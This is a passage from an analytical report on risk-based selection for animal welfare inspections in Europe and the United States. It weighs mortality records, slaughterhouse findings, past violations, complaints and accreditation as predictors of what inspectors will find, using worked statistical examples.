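| Sample-based basic control | Selection by risk or at random |
| Frequency-based basic control | A fixed interval |
| Requested basic control | An activity that by law needs an official each time, such as the export of live animals |
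| Authorisation, approval and registration | A business's need for official permission or registration |
| Prioritised effort | A new or current problem |
| Campaign | A chosen theme |
| Follow-up | A sanction at an earlier inspection |
| Control after a report | Somebody's report of a suspected problem |

The sample-based basic control combines the functions of the old zero-point control and the old prioritised control. The authority selects most of these herds by risk. Each year it analyses earlier inspection results and register data, adds its specialists' judgement, and sets new criteria, for example "dairy herds with more than 200 cows" or "herds with earlier sanctions". A herd either meets such a criterion or doesn't, so the first example would include a herd of 201 cows but not one of 199.

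The random part now normally takes place every third year. The authority wants it to show general compliance without the influence of the risk criteria, and to leave every herd with some chance of a visit. The three-year gap makes it less useful for both purposes. The comparison figure may be two years old when inspectors visit a herd under this year's criteria, and a herd that meets none of the criteria cannot be selected through this control in the years between random samples.

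A "prioritised effort" is now an in-depth check of a single problem, quite different from the prioritised control of 2020. It lets the authority react quickly when something changes in the industry. One such effort covered temperature and alarm systems in livestock lorries, and another covered how workers catch chickens before transport to slaughter. The authority first selects a problem and then the places where inspectors can examine it, so a farm's own record may matter less than whether it does the activity being checked.

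Businesses that breed, trade or board dogs come under the frequency-based control. Inspectors visit them every year, or every second year if they have a good record and no violations in the meantime. In effect, there are two risk classes, and a business moves between them based on its own results. Owners can easily understand this system, and it gives them a reason to stay in the lower-risk class.

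Politicians have influenced how many farms inspectors visit at least as much as risk analysis has. A political decision increased welfare inspections of cattle and pig herds by 5% from August 2021 to the end of 2024. Under an agreement of February 2024, the authority must inspect 20% of pig and cattle herds a year from 2025, or each herd once every five years on average. At that rate the choice of criteria matters less than at Austria's 2%, because far fewer herds with violations go uninspected.

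### Finland's fixed random share

In Finland, according to the Finnish Food Authority's *Animal welfare inspections based on sampling 2013*, inspectorates drew about a quarter of their sample at random and selected the rest by risk, with weightings for each species. Inspectors visited 545 farms that year, so about 136 were drawn at random.

With a weighting for each species, the authority can send more inspectors to one kind of farm than the number of those farms alone would justify. The weightings also avoid some awkward comparisons between species, since a death rate that would be alarming in cattle may be normal in broiler chickens. The final selection in 2013 included 244 cattle farms, 132 broiler farms, 24 fur farms and 9 goat farms.

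A random sample of 136 farms is large enough for a rough national estimate but too small for estimates for most individual species. If the random quarter was spread proportionally across species, it contained about 33 broiler farms and six fur farms. One more or one fewer fur farm in violation would change the estimate for fur farms by 17 percentage points. Denmark's practice of concentrating on a few species at a time would give better figures for each, but the figures for the other species would be older.

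### Laboratories in Britain and the United States

The law fixes more of the timetable for laboratories. In Britain, the Home Office's Animals in Science Regulation Unit inspects them under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, which still contains the minimums from the EU directive. Within those limits, the unit uses risk analysis to decide which laboratories without primates to include in the third it must inspect, and which need more inspections than the minimum.

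In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act requires the Department of Agriculture to inspect every registered research facility at least once a year, and to return until the facility has corrected any deficiencies. The department can therefore schedule extra visits to a facility based on risk, but it can't skip the annual one. The department has more freedom with animal dealers, breeders and exhibitors such as zoos, for which the Act sets no interval. For these it has used a risk-based system that relies heavily on past compliance, with more time between inspections for places with good records and several visits a year for those with poor ones.

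The American minimum applies only to facilities covered by the Act, which excludes rats, mice and birds bred for research. A laboratory that uses only these animals can go without any inspection under the Act, regardless of how many it has or what it does to them. A scoring system cannot correct this, because such a laboratory is never on the list that the department scores.

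## What can mortality and other animal records reveal?

Britain's 2007 points score included death rates, and APHA still uses them to choose farms for inspection. Their main advantage is that the records already exist. Farmers in the EU must register the birth, movements and death of all cattle, so an inspectorate can work out a cattle farm's death rate without visiting it. Records on pigs are less detailed. *Data warehouse for assessing animal health, welfare, risk management and –communication* describes a Danish database that counts cattle deaths individually but estimates pig deaths for a whole herd from the carcasses sent to rendering plants, which process dead livestock.

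Deaths are also hard to hide where a rendering company collects the carcasses, because farmers have to dispose of dead animals and the company keeps its own count. By contrast, a farmer need not tell anyone about a lame cow. Death rates differ enough between farms for a ranking to make sense. *Herd-level risk factors for cow and calf on-farm mortality*, which covers 212 Estonian dairy herds, found that the rates varied widely and concluded that register data could help find the problem herds.

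A farm can have a high death rate because of bad luck, or because the farmer puts suffering animals down promptly. Animals can also be in severe pain on a farm with a low death rate.

### Small herds and bad luck

The average Austrian cattle herd has 36 animals. Suppose that each animal has a 5% chance of dying in a year under ordinary care and a 10% chance under poor care. Suppose also that the inspectorate flags every herd that loses at least 10% of its animals in a year. It would then flag a herd of 36 if at least four animals died.

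| Herd | Care | Expected deaths a year | Chance of being flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 cattle | Ordinary | 1.8 | 10% |
| 36 cattle | Poor | 3.6 | 49% |
| 360 cattle | Ordinary | 18 | Less than 0.01% |
| 360 cattle | Poor | 36 | 53% |

If 900 small herds get ordinary care and 100 get poor care, the inspectorate will flag about 93 of those with ordinary care and 49 of those with poor care, so about two out of three flagged farms will have been flagged by chance. Among 1,000 large herds in the same proportions, it would flag about 53 with poor care and almost certainly none of the others. Lowering the cut-off for large herds to 7.5% would flag more than nine in ten of those with poor care and only about 3% of the rest.

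Counting deaths over three years instead of one reduces the share of small, ordinary herds flagged from 10% to 2%. However, it also delays detection, because a farm that deteriorated last winter still has two good years in its average. The calculation assumes that animals die independently, but one outbreak of pneumonia can kill several calves in a week, so death rates in small herds vary even more than the table shows.

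Thomann, Würbel and colleagues (2023) found in *Development of a data-driven method for assessing health and welfare* that some welfare indicators expressed as a proportion of animals were of limited use in Switzerland because herds there are small.

### Killing, age and suffering that doesn't kill

A score that penalises deaths on the farm would favour farmers who sell cows for slaughter when they should have them put down. If a farmer has a cow with a broken leg put down, his record shows one more death than if he sells her for slaughter, although selling her means she has to endure the journey. *Timely Euthanasia in the United States Dairy Industry* estimated that, in a national herd of 9.4 million dairy cows, farmers sold about 39,500 "downer" cows, which cannot stand up, when they should have had them put down.

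Mortality records are more useful when they distinguish cows that died unassisted from cows that were killed. Danish farmers have had to report this distinction since the end of 2007, a rule that followed from *Euthanasia of Danish dairy cows evaluated in two questionnaire surveys*. If most of a farm's dead cows died unassisted, the farmer may be acting too late, though some cows die without warning.

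A farm's overall death rate also depends on the ages of its animals. Suppose that 8% of calves and 4% of cows die on each of two equally good dairy farms. One keeps 100 calves with its 100 cows and has an overall death rate of 6%. The other also has 100 cows but sells most of its calves young, so it has only 20 at any time and its overall rate is 4.7%. An inspectorate should therefore compare calves with calves and cows with cows, as the Styrian researchers did by splitting cattle deaths into stillbirths and three age groups.

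Even then, the definitions have to match. Lutz, Zwygart and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Based Variables Used as Indicators of Dairy Cow Welfare at Farm Level*, reviewed 13 papers and found that researchers often did not make clear what they had counted. Some did not state the age limit for calves, or how soon after birth a death counted as a stillbirth. It is also often unclear whether mortality figures include cows sent for emergency slaughter.

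Many serious welfare problems rarely kill. A cow can be lame for months and still give milk, and a sow in a bare pen may live as long as one with straw. Carcasses might reveal some of these problems, for example through overgrown hooves or old wounds, but Obenaus and colleagues report that Austria has no standard system for rendering plant staff to record such signs.

### The mortality limit for broiler chickens

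Chance affects death rates far less in broilers, or chickens raised for meat, because a single shed may hold 30,000 of them. EU law uses these rates as a warning sign at the slaughterhouse and as a condition for keeping more birds in the same space.

*Council Directive 2007/43/EC* (2007) established the slaughterhouse check. A farmer who keeps more than 33 kg of live chicken per square metre must send each flock with a record of its daily mortality rate, cumulative daily mortality rate and breed. Under an official veterinarian's supervision, slaughterhouse staff record these details and the number of birds dead on arrival. They also check whether the figures are plausible. For example, if a farmer put 30,000 chicks in a shed, reports 600 deaths and delivers 28,000 birds, he has to account for the other 1,400.

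The veterinarian also looks for other signs of poor conditions, such as skin burns from wet litter. If the death rate or the carcasses suggest poor welfare, the veterinarian must inform the farmer and the inspectorate. The directive sets no threshold for the death rate, so this depends on the veterinarian's judgement.

There is a fixed number only for the highest stocking density. Farmers who meet extra requirements on ventilation and record-keeping may keep up to 39 kg per square metre. To go up to 42 kg, they must also meet the conditions in an annex to the directive, *Criteria for the use of increased stocking density*. Inspections in the last two years must have found no deficiencies, the farmer must follow a guide to good practice, and at least seven consecutive flocks from the shed must have had a cumulative daily mortality rate below

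1% + 0.06% × age at slaughter in days.

For a flock slaughtered at 42 days, the limit is 1% + 2.52% = 3.52%. At 35 days it is 3.1%. In a shed of 30,000 birds, 3.52% is a little over 1,000 deaths, or about 25 a day. If each flock and the cleaning after it take seven weeks, a farmer needs almost a year of flocks below the limit to qualify. The inspectorate can make an exception if the farmer shows that a higher rate had causes beyond his control.

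The cumulative rate is the sum of the daily rates, each of which is the number of birds that died that day divided by the number still in the shed. It therefore differs slightly from the share of the original flock that died. In an example from the Scottish Government's *Welfare of meat chickens and meat breeding chickens*, 549 of 20,200 birds die (2.72%), but the cumulative rate is 2.85%. The farmer sent some birds to slaughter early, so each later death was a larger share of those that remained.

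Culled birds count as deaths, so a farmer cannot lower the mortality rate by killing sick birds before they die. But this also gives a farmer who is close to the limit a reason to leave a lame chicken alive. A farmer whose flock exceeds the limit loses the right to the highest stocking density, though exceeding it is not in itself a violation. The lower density also means that fewer birds are at risk in a shed with a poor record.

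### Denmark's limits for sows

Denmark has had a mortality limit for sows, but the consequences of exceeding it were much weaker. Political agreements on veterinary policy set the limit at 16% a year and lowered it to 14% from January 2019, according to Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri's *L 138* (2025), the Danish food ministry's reply to a parliamentary committee. If a herd exceeded the limit, the farmer and the herd's veterinarian were supposed to discuss the causes and write an action plan. The agreements gave the authorities no specific penalties to impose.

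The reply concerned L 138, a 2025 bill to amend the Animal Welfare Act. The bill provided for mortality limits, special advisory visits to herds with high mortality, and staff training requirements. Søren Egge Rasmussen, a member of parliament, asked why sow mortality had risen despite the earlier limits, and what would be different this time. In March 2025, while the bill was in committee, the minister, Jacob Jensen, answered that it would lead to sanctions, which the earlier agreements had lacked. He gave no figures on whether the old limits had reduced deaths.

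High mortality is an uncertain sign of poor welfare, so an advisory visit is a sensible response. If the herd was just unlucky, the farmer loses an afternoon and perhaps a fee. If the response were a penalty, the mortality limit would have to be high enough, or the herd large enough, to rule out bad luck.

### Mortality and lameness

In *Evaluation of the performance of register data as indicators for dairy herds*, Otten, Toft and colleagues (2019) tested whether records could identify dairy herds with many lame cows. They used 40 Danish herds whose cows had been scored for lameness from 1 to 5. They classed cows scoring 4 or 5 as lame, and the ten herds with at least 16% lame cows as having high lameness. Annual cow mortality averaged 7.3% in those ten herds and 4.6% in the other thirty.

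The researchers measured performance by the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen herd with high lameness has a worse record than a randomly chosen herd without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Cow mortality had an AUC of 0.76, and the somatic cell count of the milk, which rises when cows have udder infections, had an AUC of 0.73. The share of very thin cows at slaughter (0.53) and the variation in age at first calving (0.50) were little or no better than chance. All four measures together had an AUC of 0.78, which was not significantly better than mortality alone.

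The result depends heavily on the cut-off, even though an AUC of 0.76 sounds fairly good. The numbers of herds below follow from the study's sensitivities and predictive values.

| Cut-off for annual cow mortality | Herds flagged | Flagged herds with high lameness | Herds with high lameness missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7%, the national mean | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| 3.6%, the best cut-off for these herds | 26 | 10 | 0 |

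With the national mean as the cut-off, 29% of flagged herds had high lameness, compared with 25% of all herds, so the lift was only about 1.1. The lower cut-off gave a lift of 1.5 and missed no herds with high lameness, but it flagged 26 of the 40 herds. The paper overstates how well the lower cut-off performed. It reports a specificity (the share of herds without high lameness that the method correctly leaves out) of 67% for both cut-offs, but its predictive values imply about 47% for the lower one.

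The researchers also chose the lower cut-off because it worked best on these 40 herds, so it would probably do worse elsewhere. A list of two-thirds of all farms is no use to an inspectorate that can visit only one in fifty. The Danish scheme looked only for the worst 5% of herds on a few indicators. Mortality would be useful for that purpose if the herds with the very highest mortality had poor welfare, but a study of 40 herds contains too few of those to tell.

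Mortality and lameness are linked partly because farmers put lame cows down. When Danish dairy farmers have a cow put down, the main reason is leg or hoof problems in 40% of cases. A farm's death rate therefore depends both on how many cows go lame and on how readily the farmer puts them down, which is another reason to record cows that are put down separately from those that die unassisted.

### Records compared with full welfare assessments

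Lameness is only one aspect of welfare. Several researchers have compared records with broader on-farm welfare assessments, often using the Welfare Quality protocol, a European method that relies mostly on examining the animals themselves.

*Exploring the value of routinely collected herd data*, a Dutch study that Lutz and colleagues reviewed, tested 46 variables from routine records against 22 measures of welfare on 196 dairy farms. Deaths at different stages of lactation were the most frequent predictors. The models were highly accurate for one measure (whether cows had at least two drinkers), moderately accurate for 14 and less accurate for seven. They were least accurate for how close a person can get before a cow moves away, a sign of how much she fears people, with an AUC of 0.57.

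The Dutch researchers also set the models to detect at least 97.5% of the herds with a given problem. Specificity then ranged from 0% to 81%, depending on the problem. When they instead set the models to flag at most 2.5% of herds without the problem, sensitivity ranged from 0% to 67%. An inspectorate that can make few visits would prefer the second setting because it wastes less time on good farms, but for some problems the models would then find none of the affected herds.

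Mortality also stood out in Sweden. *Using a national dairy database to identify herds with poor welfare* compared 65 register variables with welfare measures such as lameness, injuries and body condition. Lutz and colleagues reported that 28 of the variables were associated with at least one measure, and 18 remained so when they analysed variables together. Deaths and fertility problems appeared most often.

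The association between a herd's records and the condition of its animals can depend on the period the records cover. Otten, Rousing and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of animal welfare indices in dairy herds*, used records from the 90, 180 and 365 days before a farm visit. Most of the associations they found did not hold for all three periods.

In their review of 13 papers, Lutz and colleagues found that the best-confirmed link was between high cow mortality and severe lameness. Few other links appeared in more than one study, partly because researchers defined their variables differently. Only two studies, both by the same Dutch group, defined them identically. The reviewers concluded that it was too early to judge how useful such records are. Lutz, Zwygart and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between common data-based indicators and the welfare of Swiss dairy*, then assessed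 35 Swiss herds with the Welfare Quality protocol to see whether common records could predict the results.

The Swiss project that Thomann, Würbel and colleagues describe covered veal calves, pigs and poultry as well as dairy cows. Its researchers could validly estimate all the main aspects of welfare when they combined public records, private records and a farm visit. From records alone, they could usually judge normal behaviour and freedom from pain only poorly or not at all. They rated public data, which an inspectorate can get most easily, as low to medium in usefulness, and private data, such as milk yields and cell counts, as medium to high.

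### Records compared with violations

A farm can have poor welfare without breaking the law, so an inspectorate also needs to know whether records predict violations. Lutz and colleagues found only three studies of dairy or mixed cattle herds that tested this, one Danish and two Irish.

Nina Dam Otten led the Danish study, published in 2014. Her team visited 73 dairy herds and looked for the two violations that Danish inspectors found most often: sick or injured animals outside a sick pen, and animals in such a bad state that the farmer should have had them killed. They found at least one of these in 23 herds, or 32%. They then tested 25 variables from registers, first one at a time and then together. The final model had three predictors:

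- large differences in milk yield between cows in their first lactation;
- a somatic cell count of at least 250,000 per millilitre in the herd's milk;
- no more than 25 veterinary treatments a year per 100 cows.

Mortality is not among the three. The second and third make sense together, because a high cell count suggests that many cows have udder infections, and few treatments suggest that the farmer isn't treating them.

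There is good reason to doubt the model. In the first round, the researchers kept any variable with a p-value below 0.2, so about one in five unrelated variables would pass by chance. If all 25 variables were unrelated to the outcome, about five would be expected to pass, and five did. Lutz and colleagues do not list the cell count among those five, although it appears in the final model. The reviewers also did not compare the strength of associations across studies, because the methods differed too much. Before an inspectorate used these predictors, someone would have to test them on herds that were not used to select them.

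In Ireland, the aim was to detect serious neglect early. The agriculture department already had an early warning system, but cases continued to occur. Kelly, More and colleagues (2011), in *Identification of key performance indicators for on-farm animal welfare incidents*, selected 18 cattle herds with confirmed cases and looked back through their records. For the 12 herds with a clear date, they examined the year of the incident and the three years before it. Four things stood out:

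- the farmer registered calves late;
- he buried carcasses on the farm;
- he sent more and more animals to knackeries, which collect or kill animals unfit for slaughter;
- he moved animals to unknown herds.

Changes in herd size and the number of calves registered per cow showed no pattern.

Death rates based on rendering plant counts are too low where farmers bury dead animals on the farm, and the counts may be lowest on the farms with the worst neglect.

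A second Irish study compared the same 18 herds with all other herds in the country. The four signals, and a fifth for movements to slaughterhouses, differed between the two groups, but none of them, alone or combined, separated the neglected herds from the rest well enough for the researchers to recommend using them. Serious neglect is very difficult to target this way because it is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 herds have a case of serious neglect, and a signal picks out 80% of those and only 10% of the others. The inspectorate would get a list of 80 neglected herds and 9,990 others.

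### Slaughterhouse findings

An official examines the animals at the slaughterhouse, and no register can replace this examination. It can reveal bitten tails, untreated injuries and emaciation in animals from farms that no welfare inspector has visited for years.

Meat inspection findings are still an uneven record of how animals lived on the farm. Meat inspectors mainly look for things that make food unsafe, and Obenaus and colleagues note that inspectors rarely record welfare problems. Inspectors can also judge the same carcass differently. In the Styrian data, findings that explicitly described a welfare violation were so rare that the researchers had to combine them into one variable.

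Rare findings can also distort a model's predictions. Pericarditis in pigs, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, was linked to a higher predicted risk of violations, which is plausible if it reflects chronic disease in the herd. Peritonitis, an inflammation in the abdomen, was linked to a lower risk. The researchers suspect this second link arose by chance, since an earlier Austrian study had found peritonitis in only 0.1% of pigs.

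Lutz and colleagues found no two studies that confirmed the same association between slaughterhouse data and dairy welfare. Slaughter records also leave out every animal that died on the farm, so an inspectorate should read them together with the farm's death rate.

### Medicine records

A farm with few recorded treatments may have healthy animals or a farmer who doesn't treat sick ones. According to the Danish study on euthanasia, a sick cow gets into the records only if the farmer notices she is ill and decides to treat her, and somebody records the treatment correctly. Neglect can prevent any of these steps.

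High antibiotic use is ambiguous as well. In Styria, farms that received more antibiotics for cattle had a lower predicted risk of violations, while those that received more for pigs had a higher one. Obenaus and colleagues suggest that this is because farmers mostly treat cattle individually, so more medicine can mean better care, but treat pigs in groups, where high use may point to a lasting disease problem. Another possible reason is that the Austrian data included only antibiotics that veterinarians handed over to farmers, not those they injected themselves, as they commonly do with cows. The figures were also two years old by the time of the inspection.

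Medicine records are more useful when combined with signs of disease. A low number of treatments is probably a good sign on a farm with few deaths and a low cell count, but it gives an inspectorate a much better reason to visit a farm where many cows die.

### Late and missing notifications

Late paperwork can be an indirect sign of poor welfare, because it may show that a farmer is no longer coping. A farmer who is ill, depressed or overworked may stop registering calves around the time he stops checking them properly. The Irish case herds fit this explanation, and in the Swiss project, how promptly farmers reported animal movements was among the strongest predictors of poor inspection results. Authorities can measure reporting delays at almost no cost, because cattle registers already contain the date of each event and the date it was reported.

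Late reporting also flags farmers who are merely bad at paperwork. An elderly farmer who dislikes computers may report every calf late but look after all of them well. Missing data can also be misleading. In Styria, farms without a recorded home address for the farmer had a higher predicted risk, but some of them may have closed after a welfare violation. In those cases, the missing address would be a result of the violation and could not be used to predict it.

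A farmer who learns that late notifications attract inspectors can also start sending notifications on time without changing how the animals are kept. It is harder to make mortality figures look better without reducing deaths, at least where a rendering company counts the dead animals.

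## Do past violations, complaints and accreditation predict what inspectors will find?

Past violations, complaints and accreditation differ from most register data because an official, a member of the public or a private auditor has looked at the place. They should therefore be better predictors than a death rate. It is hard to measure how much better, because all three also affect how often inspectors come and how thoroughly they look.

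### Past violations

The largest set of results comes from Great Britain, where Clark, Crump and colleagues analysed 54,201 official welfare inspections from 2007 to 2013 (*Farm membership of voluntary welfare schemes results in better compliance with animal welfare legislation*, 2016). Inspectors rated each "enterprise" (one kind of livestock on one farm) on the same A to D scale as in the British points score. A C or D meant a violation.

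Inspectors visited 74% of the 32,945 enterprises only once, and found violations on 5.4% of those visits. For the roughly one quarter of enterprises visited more than once, the rate works out at 31%. These enterprises accounted for 88% of the inspections that found a violation.

A large gap would appear even if no farm ever broke the law twice, so this is not strong evidence that the same farms keep doing so. Suppose inspectors visit 100 farms, find violations on 20, and find none when they return to those 20. The 80 farms visited once have a hit rate of 0%, while the 20 visited twice have a hit rate of 50%, because half of their 40 inspections found a violation.

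The researchers' statistical model gives better evidence because it adjusted for the reason for each visit, the species, the number of animals and the year. Large differences between farms remained. The odds of a violation (the chance of one divided by the chance of none) would typically be four or five times as high on the worse of two otherwise similar farms picked at random. The model showed no remaining difference between kinds of livestock on the same farm. A farmer who neglects his sheep therefore probably neglects his cattle too, although a strict inspector who rated both on the same day would produce the same pattern.

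Denmark has tried using earlier ratings to select herds for inspection. In a 2024 campaign that Fødevarestyrelsen describes, inspectors checked cattle and sheep for signs such as thinness and rated each sign green (acceptable), yellow (borderline) or red (unacceptable). Herds selected for earlier yellow or red ratings were twice as likely as others to receive a sanction for poor welfare conditions. Yellow ratings are especially useful because they identify farms that are close to a violation but would have a clean record if inspectors noted only violations.

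Violations of other rules seem much less informative. Clark and colleagues tested one of the factors on Defra's list, compliance with other subsidy rules, and found no association with welfare violations. More than half of the farms they could match had broken one of these rules, so such violations may be too common to help identify farms likely to break welfare rules. Late calf registration was a warning sign in Irish herds with serious neglect, but a missing ear tag is weak evidence by comparison.

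### Closer scrutiny of known offenders

A place with a bad record usually gets more visits, and more visits lead to more recorded violations. The US Department of Agriculture inspects research facilities with repeated violations at least every six months instead of once a year. Suppose two laboratories keep their animals in the same conditions, and inspectors have a 50% chance of recording a violation at each visit. Over two years, the laboratory visited annually can expect one violation and the one visited every six months can expect two. An inspectorate should therefore compare violations per visit.

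A laboratory's record can also depend on who inspects it. Goodman, Chandna and Borch (2014), in *Does Accreditation by the Association for Assessment and Accreditation of Laboratory Animal Care International*, cite a 2005 federal audit that found 88% of the 50 worst repeat offenders were in the department's Eastern region, compared with 61% of the laboratories in their own sample. Eastern laboratories may have been worse, or Eastern inspectors may have been stricter, and it isn't possible to tell which from a laboratory's record alone.

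Whether a violation appears in a farm's sanction record can depend on how the inspector responded. *Kontrol med grises velfærd* (2026), a report by Denmark's national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, reviewed the food authority's inspections of pig farms from 2019 to 2024. For about 31% of violations, inspectors only gave the farmer guidance, which doesn't count as a sanction. In a sample of cases, the auditors found 19 violations of the rules on enrichment material, of which twelve led to a formal warning and seven to guidance. If the authority then selects "herds with earlier sanctions", it will pick the herds that received warnings and miss those that received guidance, even though the violations may have been equally bad.

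The Danish authority also assesses risk by herd, although more than 30% of pig producers have several herds and one has 33. A violation in one herd therefore doesn't raise the risk rating of the owner's other herds. The auditors consider this a mistake because the owner is responsible for all of them, and the British finding that violations are associated with the farm supports their view. The authority replied that it inspects the producer, even though it selects and records inspections by herd. It has asked the European Commission whether its reading of the law is correct.

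A fair test of whether past violations predict new ones would use a baseline sample, with inspectors who don't know the farms' records and spend the same time at each farm. If farms with an earlier violation still had a higher hit rate, closer scrutiny couldn't explain the difference.

### Why a corrected violation can return

In 2024, Danish inspectors normally made two follow-up checks on a farm after a sanction and also looked at whether the farmer had done anything to prevent a repeat. A political agreement abolished the second check from January 2025.

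A successful follow-up inspection predicts future compliance better for some violations than for others. A broken floor that has been repaired will probably stay repaired for years, but a farmer who has treated the three sick pigs an inspector found still has to notice and treat the next ones. Failure to care for sick and injured animals was the most frequently sanctioned problem in Danish pig herds in each of the four years to 2024. The share of herds that complied with the rules barely rose between two inspection campaigns on this problem, from 79% in 2021 to 80% in 2024.

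Some follow-ups are only document checks, which can show that a farmer bought medicine but not that a lame sow received it. Rigsrevisionen found no follow-up at all in 4 of 47 cases where the authority had detected the violation itself, and in 11 of 34 where the farm subsidy agency had detected it. These samples are small, but the second share is worryingly high.

A relapse may also go undetected for a long time. Suppose that 90 of 100 sanctioned herds have corrected their violations by the follow-up, and that each year a tenth of the herds still in compliance relapse. After three years, about 24 of the 90 will have relapsed. Under an internal rule, the Danish authority imposes a stiffer sanction for a repeat violation within two years, but it doesn't normally inspect the same herd again within three years. Inspectors would therefore find most relapses too late to count as repeats, if they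 found them at all. Producers can also escape the stiffer sanction by changing their company registration number.

A low number of recorded repeat violations is therefore poor evidence that farmers have improved. To find out whether they have, an inspectorate should make unannounced visits, a year or two later, to a random sample of farms that corrected their violations.

### Complaints

A complaint is more recent than most records and often concerns particular animals. Clark and colleagues analysed British inspections, including 7,142 that followed a complaint. The complaint inspections had far worse results than random visits to subsidy recipients.

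| Reason for visit | Inspections | Hit rate | Inspections that found unnecessary suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 7,142 | 30% | 625 (8.8%) |
| Random selection | 4,747 | 5% | 6 (0.1%) |

Complaints led to 13% of the inspections but 28% of those that found unnecessary suffering. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as species and farm size, the odds of a violation were still 3.7 times as high at a complaint visit as at a random one.

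The 30% applies only to complaints for which a veterinary risk assessment had indicated possible unnecessary suffering, because inspectors did not count other visits as complaint visits. If about half of all complaints lead to a visit, as in 2024, and inspectors find a violation on 30% of those visits, about 15 in 100 complaints end in a recorded violation. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different years and partly from different public bodies.

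The other 70% of visits may still have been worthwhile. Some complainants will have been wrong or malicious, but a farmer may also have treated, sold or buried the animal before the inspector arrived. A walker may also report a lame sheep because they can't tell from the road that it is already under veterinary care.

The public can complain only about what it sees. Dozens of people a day may see a thin horse in a field beside a footpath, while only two or three may see 30,000 chickens in a closed shed, and all of them depend on the farm for their wages. The British results don't suggest that visible animals are worse off. Compared with growing cattle, the odds of a violation were twice as high for caged hens, 24% higher for breeding pigs and 21% lower for horses.

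Suppose a district has 100 sheep farms and 100 indoor pig farms, and 20 of each have a violation. If people report half of the violations on sheep farms but only one in twenty on pig farms, the inspectorate will receive ten justified complaints about sheep farms and one about pig farms. Ranking the two kinds of farm by complaints would then make sheep farms look ten times as bad.

Complaint visits also add to the records that an inspectorate later uses to rank farms by risk. The ten sheep farms now each have a past violation, which moves them up the next ranking, while 19 of the 20 pig farms still have clean records. To limit this effect, an inspectorate can answer every serious complaint but compare complaint numbers only between farms of the same kind. A lack of complaints is weak evidence about the welfare of animals kept indoors, so the inspectorate needs reports from people who do see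 them, such as slaughterhouse veterinarians, lorry drivers and the farm's own workers.

### Assurance schemes on British farms

KilBride and colleagues reported in 2012 that British farms in private assurance or organic schemes complied better with welfare law than other farms. Clark and colleagues, who did the follow-up study, describe the difference as almost twofold higher compliance. They presumably mean the odds of compliance, because most farms outside the schemes also pass their inspections, so their pass rate could not double.

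The follow-up covered more kinds of scheme. The researchers obtained membership lists from nine of ten farm assurance schemes, five of six organic schemes, and seven of ten herd health and milk recording schemes, which test for disease or measure milk quality. Only one of ten supermarkets took part. The researchers then matched members to official inspection results by farm number or address.

| Kinds of scheme the farm belonged to | Inspections | Hit rate | Odds of a violation, adjusted |
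|---|---|---|---|
| None known | 38,131 | 23% | 1 |
| One | 13,297 | 12% | 0.53 |
| Two | 2,615 | 8% | 0.36 |
| Three | 158 | 3% | 0.14 |

The last row is based on four inspections that found a violation, so the true odds could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.51. The difference for suffering was smaller than for violations in general. Clark and colleagues write that inspectors recorded suffering in fewer than 2% of inspections of scheme members, but their figures give 2.9%, compared with 4.6% for other farms.

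The paper's title claims that membership "results in" better compliance, but the study's design can't support that. Schemes may improve farms through clear standards and yearly audits, but farmers who already obey the law may also be more likely to join, since they expect to pass. Inspectors may also have known which farms were members and judged them more leniently. However, some members were missing from the membership lists, so the researchers counted them as non-members, which probably made the difference in compliance look smaller than it was.

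For choosing which farms to inspect, whether the pattern holds matters more than what causes it. The inspectorate added scheme membership to its risk model in 2012, after the first study. But if members can expect fewer official visits, some farmers will join for that reason, and membership will then be a weaker indicator of how farmers treat their animals.

Scheme membership is also less useful for selecting farms than one might expect from the odds. The hit rate was 19.5% across all 54,201 inspections and 23.2% for farms in no known scheme. Skipping every member would therefore have raised the hit rate by a factor of only about 1.2, and would have missed 1,758 of the inspections that found a violation, or 17% of them. It is reasonable to include membership in a points score, but not to stop visiting a farm because of it.

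### Accredited laboratories in the United States

The Association for Assessment and Accreditation of Laboratory Animal Care International (AAALAC) is a private body that accredits animal research facilities. A laboratory applies and pays a fee, and at least two assessors visit. AAALAC then inspects the laboratory every three years, on dates the laboratory knows in advance. Researchers often call AAALAC accreditation the "gold standard".

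Goodman and colleagues tested whether accredited laboratories obeyed the Animal Welfare Act better than unaccredited ones. They began with all 1,230 research facilities registered with the Department of Agriculture in fiscal years 2010 and 2011. They excluded those that had no animals covered by the Act, lacked inspection reports, didn't stay registered throughout or changed their accreditation status. This left 315 accredited laboratories and 508 others.

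Over the two years, inspectors recorded an average of 2.13 violations at accredited laboratories and 1.56 at the others. After adjustment for the number of animals and the region, accredited laboratories had 24% more violations. Based on the standard error, the plausible range is 1% to 52% more, which is weak evidence of a difference but makes a large benefit from accreditation unlikely. The gap was wider for veterinary care, animal husbandry and staff qualifications, though only 42 violations concerned staff qualifications.

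Size is the main confounder. Accredited laboratories had an average of 4,194 regulated animals, against 1,111 at the others, and large institutions have more buildings, species and projects where an inspector can find violations. The researchers adjusted only for the number of animals. Dividing violations by animals instead gives about 0.5 per 1,000 animals at accredited laboratories and about 1.4 at the others, which reverses the result. That measure isn't fair either, because a single violation can cover many animals. One laboratory received a single violation for housing 1,100 primates individually without the required scientific justification.

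The study also counted violations without considering how serious they were, and didn't adjust for the number of inspections. Laboratories with repeated violations are inspected more often, so the lack of adjustment could exaggerate differences between the two groups. The researchers couldn't distinguish full accreditation from probation because the association doesn't disclose probationary status.

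Two of the three authors worked for the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, and the third was its paid consultant. This is a reason to check their choices closely, but government inspectors recorded the violations, so others can repeat the analysis. The association's director defended its work in a letter to *Science*, *A defense of animal welfare accreditation* (Newcomer, 2015), and responded to the study in *Comment on AAALAC International and compliance with animal welfare laws* (Newcomer and McGlone, 2015). Goodman (2015) replied that the association had failed to meaningfully address the concerns.

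The British and American results can both be right because they concern different schemes. Most of the British schemes audited farms about once a year, while AAALAC visits every three years. The British researchers also measured the chance of a violation at each inspection, which is less sensitive to the number of visits than a two-year total. An inspectorate has to use its own inspection results to check whether membership of each scheme predicts compliance, because a finding about one scheme may not apply to another.

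### Lighter inspection of accredited laboratories

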